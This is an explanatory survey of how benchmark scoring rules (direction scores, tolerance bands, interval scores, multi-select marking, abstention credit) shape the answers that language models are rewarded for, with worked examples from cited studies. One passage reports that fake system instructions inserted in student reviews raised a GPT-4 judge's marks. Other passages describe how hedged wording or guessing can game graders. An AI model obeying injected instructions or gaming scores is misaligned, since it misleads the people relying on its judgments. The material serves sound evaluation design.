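The researchers started with working solutions to eight past competitions on Kaggle, a data-science site. Three models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3) each proposed and implemented 12 changes per competition, giving 288 ideas. The researchers asked for an improvement in half the cases and a plausible change that would make the score worse in the other half. After excluding failed runs and unusable predictions, they analysed 269 ideas. They measured every score change in standard deviations (σ) of the actual score changes in the same competition,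 with positive values for improvements.

Five models then received each idea, the current code and its score, and the code changes, and predicted the new score. The researchers fitted a line to each model's predicted changes as a function of the actual changes. *R*² is the share of the variation in the predicted changes that the line explains, and the slope is the average increase in the predicted change for each extra 1σ of actual change. The last column follows from figures in the paper but does not appear there.

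| Model | Direction right | *R*² | Slope of predicted on actual | Slope of actual on predicted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only four percentage points on direction, but GPT-6 Astra's *R*² is more than twice as high. This difference matters when choosing experiments. Under a simple model with normally distributed outcomes, Bansal and colleagues estimate that Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would achieve, on average, about 70% of the best idea's gain, compared with 36% for Kimi K3's.

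Always answering "worse" would be right at most about 57% of the time, based on the published shares of ideas that improved the score. A harder baseline is to always predict the direction that the prompt asked the proposer for, which would be right up to about 74% of the time by the same calculation. The predictors didn't see that request, and the proposers had instructions not to hint at it, but a strong model might still recognise the kind of idea that people expect to fail. Only three of the five models did better than 74%.

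Results varied widely between competitions. *R*² for Opus 5.5 was 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. More reasoning helped the three strongest models, raising *R*² for Opus 5.5 from 0.35 to 0.49. The researchers found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas.

Many of the actual changes were smaller than 0.25σ, and the researchers note that the sign of these changes may depend on how the data happened to be split for training and testing. Every model's directional accuracy rose when they left out the ideas that produced such small changes. They ran each idea only once, so they couldn't measure the noise directly. In a separate check, two models implemented the same 66 ideas, and their results were within 0.25σ of each other for 58 of them.

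### Were the predicted changes too small?

All five slopes are below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates the size of changes. For an actual change of +2σ, for instance, the fitted prediction for Opus 5.5 is only about +1.2σ. But a good forecaster should also produce a slope below 1, because the best predictions under squared error vary less than the outcomes.

If a forecaster always reports the true mean of the possible outcomes given what they know, the slope from regressing predicted values on actual values equals *R*². Opus 5.5 has an *R*² of 0.49, so its ideal slope would be 0.49, but its slope is 0.61. The other four slopes are also higher than the corresponding *R*².

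The reverse slope measures how much the actual result changed, on average, for each unit of change in the prediction. It would be 1 for an ideal forecaster. The product of the two slopes is *R*², so the reverse slope is *R*² divided by the published slope. It falls between 0.62 and 0.80, so for a given prediction, the predicted size was too large on average. When Opus 5.5 predicted an extra 1σ of improvement, the actual result was only about 0.8σ better on average.

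This calculation uses rounded figures that pool eight competitions. If the 269 ideas were independent, the standard error of the reverse slope would be about 0.05 for Opus 5.5 and 0.10 for Kimi K3, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the result. The true uncertainty is larger because some ideas build on others and a few very large changes could strongly affect the slope. The pattern may also differ between competitions.

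The prompt also asks what the score "will be" without specifying a mean, median or other summary, so the models may not have been trying to report means. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), which also has models predict experimental results, avoids this ambiguity by asking for the median gain from a single run. Reporting medians probably doesn't explain the result here, though. If an idea is likely to do little but might do a lot, its median effect is closer to zero than its mean effect, so reporting medians would push the reverse slope above 1.

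The published slope is misleading because, like the chart of essay estimates at each true grade, it groups forecasts by what happened. Tichy (2023) gives an extreme case in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*. If a shop sells none of an item on some day, any forecast of average sales above zero was too high for that day, even if the forecasts are right on average. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) makes a similar point about judging forecasters only on extreme events. The confidence check in EconCausal has the same flaw. Lee and colleagues calculate it separately for each true label, so even a well-calibrated model would look overconfident on a rare one.

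Developers who mistake good forecasts for overly conservative ones can make them worse by trying to correct them. Stretching Opus 5.5's predictions until the published slope reached 1 would raise their average squared error from about 0.54 to 1.04, in units of the variance of the outcomes. That is slightly worse than predicting the average change for every idea, which would give an error of 1.00. Shrinking the predictions by a fifth would lower the error slightly, to 0.51.

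### Repairing a direction score

One way to stop noise from deciding the mark is to use a dead zone, a band around zero in which the grader ignores the sign. The grader can leave out cases that fall in the band or treat them as a "no change" category. Leaving them out is simple, but then a respondent who predicts a big move loses no marks when nothing happens. It can also change the best answer. Under the rents belief at the start of this section, a rise is more likely than a fall (0.60 to 0.38), but if the dead zone covers small changes, a large fall is more likely than a large rise (0.36 to 0.30).

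Designers should therefore base the width of the neutral band on the measurement noise, which they can estimate by repeating some of the measurements. They should fix the width before seeing the results and state it in the question. If the band is too wide, a model can score well by always answering "neutral". For the large companies in LEAF, 18% of price movements were within 0.5% of zero, but an earlier benchmark's band of 2% would have covered 55%, so that answer would have been right more than half the time.

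*Trading-R1* (2025), a method for training a model to make trading decisions, treats the band as a category. It rewards "hold" if the share's return is inside the band and penalizes it otherwise. A buy or sell decision in the right direction earns credit based on how well its strength matches the size of the move. The method measures returns relative to the market, which also removes much of the advantage of always answering "buy" when the market is rising.

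Balancing the directions is easiest when designers can choose the questions, as Bansal and colleagues did by asking for both good and bad ideas. Otherwise, designers can subtract the accuracy of always answering "up" on the same cases, as Cheung did. This takes the same amount off everyone's score, so it doesn't change which answers score best.

Cheung also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on rises and the accuracy on falls. Any constant answer scores 50% on this measure, but the measure changes which answer is best. If 70% of cases are rises, a correct "fall" is worth more than twice as much as a correct "rise", so a respondent should answer "rise" only when they are more than 70% sure of it. Someone who is 60% sure of a rise does best by answering "fall". Balanced accuracy therefore suits a test of whether forecasters can spot exceptions, but not a service whose users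 will act on the stated direction.

The size of an effect needs its own score. In CivWorldBench, Li and colleagues add up the absolute errors in the predicted effects, divide by the total size of the true effects and subtract the result from 1. Exact predictions score 1, predicting no effect scores 0, and exaggerated predictions can score below 0. Because this score uses absolute error, it rewards predicting the median, so the question should ask for the median effect.

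Respondents should also be able to give the direction and the size as separate answers. If there is a 60% chance that rents will rise by 1% and a 40% chance that they will fall by 5%, the more likely direction is up, but the mean is a fall of 1.4%. If the grader takes the direction from the sign of a single number, a respondent who gives the mean as the best estimate of size will probably lose credit for direction.

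## Tolerance bands and near-miss credit

A tolerance band accepts only answers close to the true value, whereas a direction score accepts any size of change. An absolute band has a fixed width, such as 50 people either side of the true attendance at a meeting. A relative band is a share of the true value, such as 5%. On an ordered scale, the usual band is "within one grade", which gives full marks for the exact grade and the grades next to it. An answer just outside the band scores zero, the same as one that is far off.

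### The answer that captures the most probability

With a tolerance band, an answer's expected score is the probability that the true value falls within the band around that answer. The expected score is therefore highest for the answer whose band contains the most probability.

The respondent from the first rents question gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40 to the five categories from "large fall" to "large rise". If the grader gives full credit for answers within one step of the outcome, "small rise" earns credit when the outcome is any of the last three categories, so its expected score is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.65. "Large rise" is the most likely category, but it earns credit only for the last two, so its expected score is 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55.

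"Small rise" is also the median of this belief, but that is a coincidence. The next table uses a different belief about rents.

| Answer | Probability | Expected score within one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 large fall | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 small fall | 0.20 | **0.60** |
| 3 no change | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 4 small rise | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 5 large rise | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The most likely category is 5, the median is 3 and the mean is 3.05. Answering 2 gives the highest expected score, and reporting any of these three summaries gives the lowest in the table.

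Giving less than full credit for a near miss weakens this effect. The expected score is again (1 − *c*)*p* + *cP*, where *c* is the credit for a near miss and *P* is now the total probability of the chosen answer and those within one step of it. Under the first belief about rents, "small rise" beats "large rise" only if *c* is above about 0.71. At half credit, "large rise" has an expected score of 0.475, compared with 0.40 for "small rise".

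### Absolute and relative bands for numbers

The tolerance band for a numerical answer is best placed when the model's probability density for the true value is the same at both ends. If the density were higher at one end, moving the band toward that end would gain more probability than it lost.

This table shows how much the type of band matters. It gives the chance that each of three answers counts as right under the lognormal belief about attendance, which has a median of 100.

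| Answer | Within 10 people of the truth | Within 5% of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (the mode) | **13.0%** | 2.4% |
| 100 (the median) | 8.0% | **4.0%** |
| 165 (the mean) | 4.3% | 3.5% |

A narrow absolute band favours an answer of about 37, the most likely single value under the belief. A narrow relative band favours about 100 because the band widens as the numbers grow. A 5% band spans about 10 people at 100 but fewer than 4 at 37. Penalties for distance reverse these results, with absolute error favouring 100 and percentage error favouring 37. Switching from average percentage error to "within 5%" therefore changes the best answer from 37 to 100, even though both measures seem to be about relative accuracy.

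The best answer also depends on the width of the band. With this belief, the best answer under an absolute band of *w* people either side is the square root of 37² + *w*². That is 38 when *w* is 10, 62 when *w* is 50 and 107 when *w* is 100. Respondents can't work out the best answer unless the question includes the width.

Gneiting gives the general result for which answer maximizes the expected score. With an absolute band, it is the midpoint of the interval of the band's width that holds the most probability. With a band that allows the answer to be off by a fixed ratio, it is the midpoint found the same way on a logarithmic scale.

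### Why a narrow band doesn't solve the problem of the mode

If the designer wants the most likely value (the mode), a very narrow band can help, because the best answer approaches the mode as the band shrinks, under conditions that *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) sets out. But Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, proved that no score rewards the mode for every continuous belief. Exact match rewards the mode for a list of categories, but an exact hit on a continuous quantity has probability zero.

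Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, show that no score can always favour the mode, even if odd beliefs, such as those with a very tall, very thin spike, are excluded and every belief is smooth with a single peak. Suppose a belief is almost flat between two numbers, with a barely visible peak at one point. Moving the peak elsewhere in that range changes the mode but hardly changes the expected score of any answer. A score that always favoured the mode would therefore have to rate the old and new peaks equally over every such flat stretch. They prove that it would then have to give all answers the same expected score, so it couldn't favour the mode.

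Narrow bands also produce noisy results, because few answers land inside them. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, discuss Heinrich's simulation of a distribution with two peaks of unequal height. For each of six bands, from 0.5 down to 0.001 either side, Heinrich drew 1,000 samples and found the answer whose band captured the most points in each sample. At every width, this answer was nearer to the taller peak in at most 438 of the samples. Dearborn and Frongillo point out that, for the full distribution, the best band is near the taller peak if it is narrow enough. The samples were too small to show this. A benchmark with a few hundred questions and a very tight band may have a similar problem.

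### Why the end grades never win

On a scale from 0 to 5 with a one-grade band, an answer of 0 counts as right if the truth is 0 or 1, and an answer of 1 counts as right if the truth is 0, 1 or 2. An answer of 1 is therefore right whenever 0 would be, and also when the truth is 2. A respondent gains nothing by answering 0 instead of 1, even when certain that the truth is 0. Likewise, 5 never scores better than 4.

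A rater who can only tell the bottom half of the scale from the top half could give a 1 to everything graded 0, 1 or 2 and a 4 to everything graded 3, 4 or 5. Every rating would be within one of the true grade, so the rater would score 100% under a within-one tolerance. If all six grades were equally common, the rater would be exactly right on a third of the cases and have a mean absolute error of 0.67.

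Quadratic weighted kappa doesn't reveal the problem with this rater either. The average squared error is also 0.67, compared with 5.17 if we shuffle the grades at random, so kappa is 1 − 0.67/5.17 = 0.87.

Half credit for near misses partly fixes the problem. The two-answer rater's score falls to 67%, and 0 becomes a better answer than 1 when its probability exceeds that of 1 and 2 combined. A respondent who gives 45% to 0, 35% to 1 and 20% to 2 still gets a higher expected score by answering 1.

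### The clock drawings

Zhang and colleagues' study of clock drawings shows how much a within-one score can leave out. They built a nearly balanced test of 597 drawings, with 100 for each grade from 1 to 5 and all 97 available drawings graded 0. The table compares three of their models with the two-answer rater. The rater's figures assume the same mix of grades and the same cut-off for impairment (3 or lower).

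| Rater | Within one grade | Mean absolute error | Impaired drawings flagged | Unimpaired drawings cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-answer rater (calculated) | 100% | 0.67 | 75% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 0.67 | 88% | 81% |
| Best trained vision model | 91% | 0.52 | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 0.75 | 97% | 45% |

The vision model has a clearly lower average error than GPT-5, but the within-one-grade score doesn't show this. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 matters more for patients. Their within-one-grade scores are only three points apart, yet GPT-5.4 wrongly flags 55% of the unimpaired drawings, compared with 19% for GPT-5. Grading a 4 as a 3 changes the screening result, but the band still counts it as correct.

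GPT-5 often avoided the end grades. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings whose true grade was 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 whose true grade was 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided the top grade even more, giving a 5 to only 3 of those 100. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on a separate set of 386 drawings from Thailand.

Zhang and colleagues tried two changes to GPT-5's prompt:

| Prompt | Mean absolute error | True 0s graded 0 | True 5s graded 5 |
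|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 graded examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without clinical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped a good deal at the top of the scale but only slightly at the bottom. The second change removed medical language to test whether it was making the model cautious. The results got worse overall, which counts against that explanation.

The researchers conclude that the compression is a scoring habit rather than a failure to distinguish between drawings. They note that GPT-5 was able to use the top grade, since it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings whose true grade was 4. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of the true 5s, so it may be unable to tell 4s from 5s, at least with the original prompt. The evidence for a habit is better at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the true 0s and to only two of the true 1s. It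 could evidently tell 0s from 1s but underused the lowest grade.

The within-one score hid this compression, but the study does not show that the score caused it. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may have passed on people's reluctance to give extreme ratings, but they did not test this. A table of the grades given for each true grade would show the compression, whatever its cause.

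### Five per cent on charts

Evaluations that ask questions about charts often accept numerical answers within 5% of the correct value. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists nine earlier papers that use this band, including those that introduced the benchmarks ChartQA and PlotQA. The band allows for error when a reader has to estimate a value from an axis.

A 5% margin makes no sense for years. If the correct answer is 2010, the margin is just over 100 years, so 1910 and 2110 both count as right. *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires an exact match for years and keeps the 5% margin for other numbers. *SketchVL* (2026) puts the same rule into the instructions for its model judge. An earlier benchmark of questions about images, in *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (2023), allows 10% error on numerical answers. For dates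 it allows one year of error, because sources often only estimate when historical events happened.

The 5% rule is still in use. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) applies it to the numerical questions in three benchmarks, except that years in ChartQAPro must match exactly.

A relative band needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which calendar years lack, as do temperatures in Celsius. A 5% margin on 20°C is one degree, but the same temperature is 293 kelvin, where 5% is nearly 15 degrees. The band also has zero width when the true value is zero. *PlotChain* (2026), a test of reading engineering plots, avoids this by accepting an answer within either an absolute or a relative tolerance.

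Relative tolerance bands don't match how people misread charts. On an axis from 0 to 100, someone might misjudge the height of any bar by about one unit, which is an error of about 1% for a bar at 95 but 20% for a bar at 5. PlotChain sets separate tolerances for each kind of plot and value, to reflect what a person could realistically read from the axis.

Testing people on the actual questions is a useful check. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, chose a 2% band for charts without printed values after finding that human estimates "consistently fall within a 2% error margin". But in their results, people scored only 78.6% overall and 52% on real charts that combine bars and lines. Some of those misses may come from reading the wrong bar or line, and such mistakes shouldn't earn credit under a wider band. Even so, the results don't support the claim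 that people are consistently within 2%.

A grader can also allow small errors within a band and apply graded penalties beyond it. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well software converts documents into text and data, allows small differences in chart values that a reader must estimate from an axis. For larger errors, the deduction depends on how badly the error could mislead a reader. An error in the most serious class takes at least 10 points off a score out of 100, however much of the page is correct. The researchers defined the classes using their own judgement, and users can change the penalties.

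### Choosing the width

Measurement error limits how narrow a band can usefully be. If repeated measurements of the same quantity have a standard deviation of 2 units, a forecaster who knew the true value would land within 2 units of a single measurement only 68% of the time, and within 4 units 95% of the time. If the band is narrower than about two standard deviations, designers should report the highest hit rate a forecaster could expect next to the scores.

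Answers may vary because of the analysis method rather than the measuring instrument. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, bases its absolute tolerances on how much results would differ between reasonable methods. For example, it allows answers to differ by 50 to 100 cells to account for small differences in how analysts filter the data.

Even pure calculations need a tolerance band, because of rounding. Nusrat (2026) describes a careful method in *MedPhysBench* for setting the band on questions about radiation doses and shielding. For 300 questions of each type and level, he changed the decimal inputs at random by up to 0.05%, repeated this 20 times and recorded the largest change in each answer. He then took a value that covered 99% of the questions, added the rounding of the final answer and chose the narrowest of five standard bands that covered the total. For most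 types of question, the band was 1%.

To find which mistakes such a band would miss, Nusrat also computed the answers that 97 known errors would produce. When an error's typical effect was at least twice the width of the band, the grader rejected 71% to 100% of the resulting answers. When the effect was smaller than the band, it rejected at most 48%. In the most complex beam calibrations, the grader never caught the omission of either of two required corrections, so a final answer within the band can't confirm that a model followed the correct procedure.

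In 19 of 20 calculations of one type, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the serious mistake of leaving out a correction for distance from the radiation source, which makes the result 3.0% to 6.5% too high. The 1% band caught this, but the 5% band common in chart questions would have accepted any result less than 5% too high. In the most complex calibrations, the correct answers varied so little that one constant answer was right 29% of the time, so designers should also check how well the best constant answer does.

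A tolerance band should be no wider than the error the user can accept. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) considers researchers who read averages from published charts to combine the results of several studies. Suppose two groups have averages of 20 and 22, with a standard deviation of 5, so the difference between them is 0.40 standard deviations. If each reading can be off by up to 5%, the apparent difference could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.82. A model could therefore get full marks under a 5% tolerance and still hide a real effect. To keep the difference within 0.1 of its true value, each reading would have to be within about 1.2%.

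If the measurement error is larger than the error the user can accept, no tolerance band is satisfactory. The designer then needs better measurements or a less precise question.

### Acceptable ranges in SciPredict

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict the results of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Its 405 questions came from studies published after March 2025, and 28% of them required a numerical answer. For each of these, experts in the field set an acceptable range based on the precision of the measurements and the variability of the experiment. A prediction inside the range counted as right.

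Across all question types, the 15 models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. The models generally did best on multiple-choice questions and worst on numerical ones, partly because of how the answers were scored. A guess among three or four options will often be right, while the chance of hitting a numerical range depends on how wide the experts made it. Wider ranges would raise the numerical scores even if the predictions stayed the same.

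The experts were much better than the models at knowing when to trust their predictions. They were right on about 5% of the questions they thought impossible to answer without running the experiment, and on about 80% of those they thought most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% no matter how predictable they rated the question.

Sehwag and colleagues say the ranges capture whether a prediction is accurate enough for planning experiments. But precision and variability determine how closely a repeat of the experiment would match, while the accuracy needed for planning depends on the decision. A prediction that is off by 10 percentage points could help a chemist choose between two catalysts whose yields differ by 30 points, even if repeat runs differ by only 2. It would not help the chemist choose between two catalysts whose yields differ by 3 points.

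### Why report several widths

Any single tolerance width can favour one model over another, so it helps to report several. Carstensen compared general-purpose models with DePlot, an older and much smaller model built to turn charts into tables. The scores below, for 529 PlotQA charts, combine the share of true values that a system found with the share of the values it gave that were right.

| System | Within 1% | Within 2% | Within 5% | Within 10% |
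|---|---|---|---|---|
| DePlot | 82.8 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8 | 83.0 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 31.7 | 42.9 | 56.7 | 64.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores eight points below DePlot with a 1% tolerance and more than four points above it with a 10% tolerance. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. DePlot's readings are more precise when they are right, perhaps because its training included charts from the same generator. Carstensen says he chose 5% as the main width after seeing some results, which is a good reason to report results for other widths too.

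Changing the tolerance band doesn't always change the ranking. The system in ChartAgent kept its lead at every width its developers tried. In *WirelessBench* (2026), a test on wireless networks, the leader also stayed ahead, but the gap depended heavily on the band. Tightening the band to 0.1% lowered GPT-4o's score from 68.0% to 51.8%, while the benchmark's own reference system, which checks its answers with software tools, fell only from 84.6% to 79.1%. The drop shows how many of a model's answers were close but not exact, since errors of unit or magnitude fail at both widths.

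*TerraBench* (2026), which tests agents on environmental data, reports both a strict hit rate and a score that gives partial credit for near misses. Readers can then see whether a model with a low hit rate was usually close.

A designer who needs a single number can average the scores at different widths. On the five-step rents scale, the average of the scores for exact match, within one step, within two and within three is the same as the absolute-distance score, which takes off a quarter of the mark per step. For "small rise" under the first rents belief, the four scores are 0.15, 0.65, 0.70 and 1.00, and their average is 0.625, as under the absolute-distance scheme. The averaged score rewards answering with the median, although none of the four does so reliably on its own.

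## Ranges, lists, vague answers and declining to answer

When respondents may answer with a range, they choose its width, whereas the grader chooses the width of a tolerance band. Giving credit to any range that contains the truth rewards the widest one. Someone who says that between zero and eight billion people attended a meeting is certain to be right. Lists and vague wording can also cover several outcomes, and a respondent who declines to answer doesn't commit to any.

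### Ranges

Penalizing width isn't enough to fix this. Suppose lower scores are better, and a grader adds one point per person of width and a flat 100 points for a miss. Under the earlier lognormal belief about attendance, with a median of 100, no single figure has more than about a 0.66% chance of being right. Each extra person of width therefore reduces the expected penalty for a miss by at most about 0.66 points but adds a full point for width. The best-scoring answer is a range of zero width, which will almost certainly miss.

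The interval score, which goes back to Winkler (1972), penalizes a range more the further the truth falls outside it. For a range that should contain the truth 80% of the time, the score is the width plus ten points for every unit by which the truth falls outside. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007) gives the general formula, in which the multiplier is 2/α for a range that should miss with probability α. A range of 28 to 360 scores 332 if 150 people came, and 332 + 10 × 40 = 732 if 400 came.

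Raising the top of the range by one person loses one point but prevents a ten-point loss if the truth is higher, so it improves the expected score as long as the chance of a higher truth is above 10%. The same reasoning applies at the bottom. The best range therefore runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, which for this belief is 28 to 360.

| Range | Chance that it contains the truth | Expected interval score (lower is better) |
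|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | 8% | 1,050 |
| 37 to 272 | 68% | 649 |
| 28 to 360 | 80% | **623** |
| 0 to 232 | 80% | 696 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 99% | 1,052 |

The range from 0 to 232 is just as likely to contain the truth as the best-scoring range, and it is 100 people narrower. It scores worse because it misses only when the truth is above 232, where this belief has a long tail. "Give an 80% range" is therefore ambiguous, and a designer who uses the interval score should ask for the 10% and 90% quantiles.

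If a test mixes small and large quantities, the large ones will dominate the average score. For positive quantities, scoring the logarithms of the answers avoids this. It doesn't change the best range to give, because the 10% quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 10% quantile.

Language models tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models for 99% ranges on rough-estimate questions and found that they contained the truth only about 65% of the time. A statistical correction raised coverage to 99% and cut the average interval score by 54%. At the 99% level the multiplier is 200, so a range that is slightly too narrow can incur a large penalty.

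Coverage is easy to game if it is the only measure. A model that gives an absurdly wide range on four out of five questions and an absurdly narrow one on the fifth will have exactly 80% coverage, but its ranges will be useless.

### Lists of answers

Some multiple-choice questions have more than one correct option. Suppose the grader gives full marks for selecting exactly the correct options, half marks for a correct but incomplete selection, and nothing if the selection includes a wrong option. A respondent has ruled out every option except A and B, and thinks A is 95% likely to be correct and B 60% likely, independently of each other.

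Choosing A alone earns full marks if only A is correct (probability 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38) and half marks if both options are correct (probability 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57). Its expected score is 0.38 + 0.57/2 = 0.665. Choosing both earns full marks if both are correct and nothing otherwise, so its expected score is 0.57. Under exact marking, choosing both has the higher expected score, at 0.57 compared with 0.38 for A alone.

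With two options, the respondent should leave B out if its probability is below 1/(2 − *c*), where *c* is the credit for an incomplete selection. This threshold is one half under exact marking and two thirds at half credit. The incentive to omit options can be much stronger when there are more of them. If eight options are each 90% likely to be correct, all eight are correct only 43% of the time, so the full list has an expected score of 0.43. Naming just one option earns at least half marks 90% of the time, so it has a higher expected score of at least 0.45, even though the respondent thinks each of the eight is probably correct.

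Marking each option separately removes this problem. If each option correctly included or left out earns an equal share of the mark, the respondent should include every option that is more than 50% likely to be correct, regardless of the other options.

*INS-ActBench*, the actuarial test, rescored questions about long insurance cases with half credit for selections that were correct but incomplete. Only these answers gain points, so their share of a model's answers is twice the increase in its score. The last two columns below use this to split up each model's answers.

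| Model | Exact marking | With half credit | Correct but incomplete (calculated) | All other wrong answers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.3 | 64.3 | 16% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.5 | 69.5 | 28% | 17% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 44.6 | 62.1 | 35% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.3 | 57.5 | 28% | 28% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24.8 | 37.7 | 26% | 49% |

The change puts Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of GPT-5.5. The researchers' inference that models mainly overlook correct options clearly holds for only two of the nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. The two kinds of error were about equally common for three others, and incomplete answers were the less common kind for the remaining four, including GPT-5.5.

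The rescoring can't show that any model was hedging. The researchers told the models in the prompt that a missing option would earn zero, just like a wrong one, and applied half credit only afterwards. The models therefore had no reason to leave out options they rated as probably correct. They may have overlooked evidence in the case or judged the missing options to be wrong. To find out whether half credit makes models select fewer options, someone would have to state the half-credit rule in the prompt and compare the selections under the two rules.

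### Wording that fits any outcome

In free text, a respondent can hedge without giving a range or a list. "Rents could move sharply, depending on what the main employer decides" fits a large fall, a large rise and, because of the word "could", no change. A judge who gives credit unless the outcome contradicts the text will always mark it right. Under the first rents belief, "rents will rise" has only a 55% chance of earning credit, and "rents will rise sharply" has a 40% chance.

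Instructions inserted in an answer can also sway a language model acting as judge. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, had GPT-4 mark students' reviews of each other's homework by comparing them with the instructor's review. When each student's review included a fake system instruction asking for a slightly higher mark, the marks rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt warned GPT-4 about such tricks.

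Their alternative gives the language model only two jobs, which are summarising and reading. It works in four steps:

1. The model summarises the instructor's reviews of all the submissions for one assignment into a list of points, such as "the proof has a gap".
2. For each submission, it records whether the instructor's review agrees or disagrees with each point. The share of agreement across submissions is the point's base rate.
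3. It reads the student's review in the same way, but with a third possibility, that the review doesn't mention the point. The method treats agreement as a probability of 1, disagreement as 0 and silence as the base rate.
4. A proper scoring rule compares those probabilities with the instructor's view, and a formula combines the results across points.

Suppose 20% of submissions have a gap in the proof. The table shows the marks for this point, using the version of the rule in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

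| Student's review | The proof has a gap | The proof has no gap | Expected mark for someone who knows only the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a gap" | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| "There is no gap" | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the homework gets 0.5 on average whatever they write, so vague praise and confident guesses earn no more than writing nothing. Spotting a gap earns more than correctly reporting that there is none, because gaps are rarer. This later form of the rule is the one to implement, because the version printed in the earlier paper swaps the two marks for wrong claims. Under that version, a student who knew only the base rate would do best to write "there is no gap", which has an expected mark of 0.575.

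Wu and Hartline prove that the method rewards honesty on two conditions. The language model must read the texts correctly, and the student must either know the truth about a point or know nothing beyond the base rate. They also prove that, even if the language model makes mistakes, a student who hasn't looked at the work can't expect to beat "I don't know". The condition on the student's knowledge is reasonable for checking a proof but not for forecasting. A forecaster who thinks a rise in rents is 60% likely knows more than the base rate and less than the truth, and sorting their text into "agree", "disagree" or "not mentioned" loses that partial knowledge. Forecasts need a judge that turns the wording into a full set of probabilities, or a question that asks for them directly.

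The evidence that the method gives sensible marks is mixed. In three university classes, the most consistent version had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the instructor's marks for the reviews. Asking GPT-4 directly for a mark gave a higher correlation in two of the classes (0.84 and 0.73) and a lower one in the third (0.43). In all three classes, the method's marks correlated better with students' overall grades than GPT-4's direct marks did. Each correlation is based on only 12 to 24 students.

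Lu and colleagues keep the reading steps and fit the scoring rule to the instructor's marks, allowing only proper rules. On 516 reviews from two of the classes, the fitted rule's scores for individual reviews had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's marks, compared with 0.29 for an unfitted rule that averages across points. Some of that gain may be overfitting, since the rule has six adjustable values per point and each assignment had only about 23 reviews. They note that the marks they fitted to, whether from the instructor or a model judge, are not proper themselves and might encourage guessing or padding.

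### When "I don't know" should pay

Kalai and colleagues show that right/wrong marking never favours declining to answer. If a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, then any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that admits when it is unsure will therefore score lower, on average, than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

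Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, but its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four older benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, also give no credit for abstaining. It argues that the incentive to guess is clearest in multiple-choice tests, where even a random guess has a fair chance of being right. More accurate models won't remove the problem because, as Kalai and colleagues note, some questions can't be answered.

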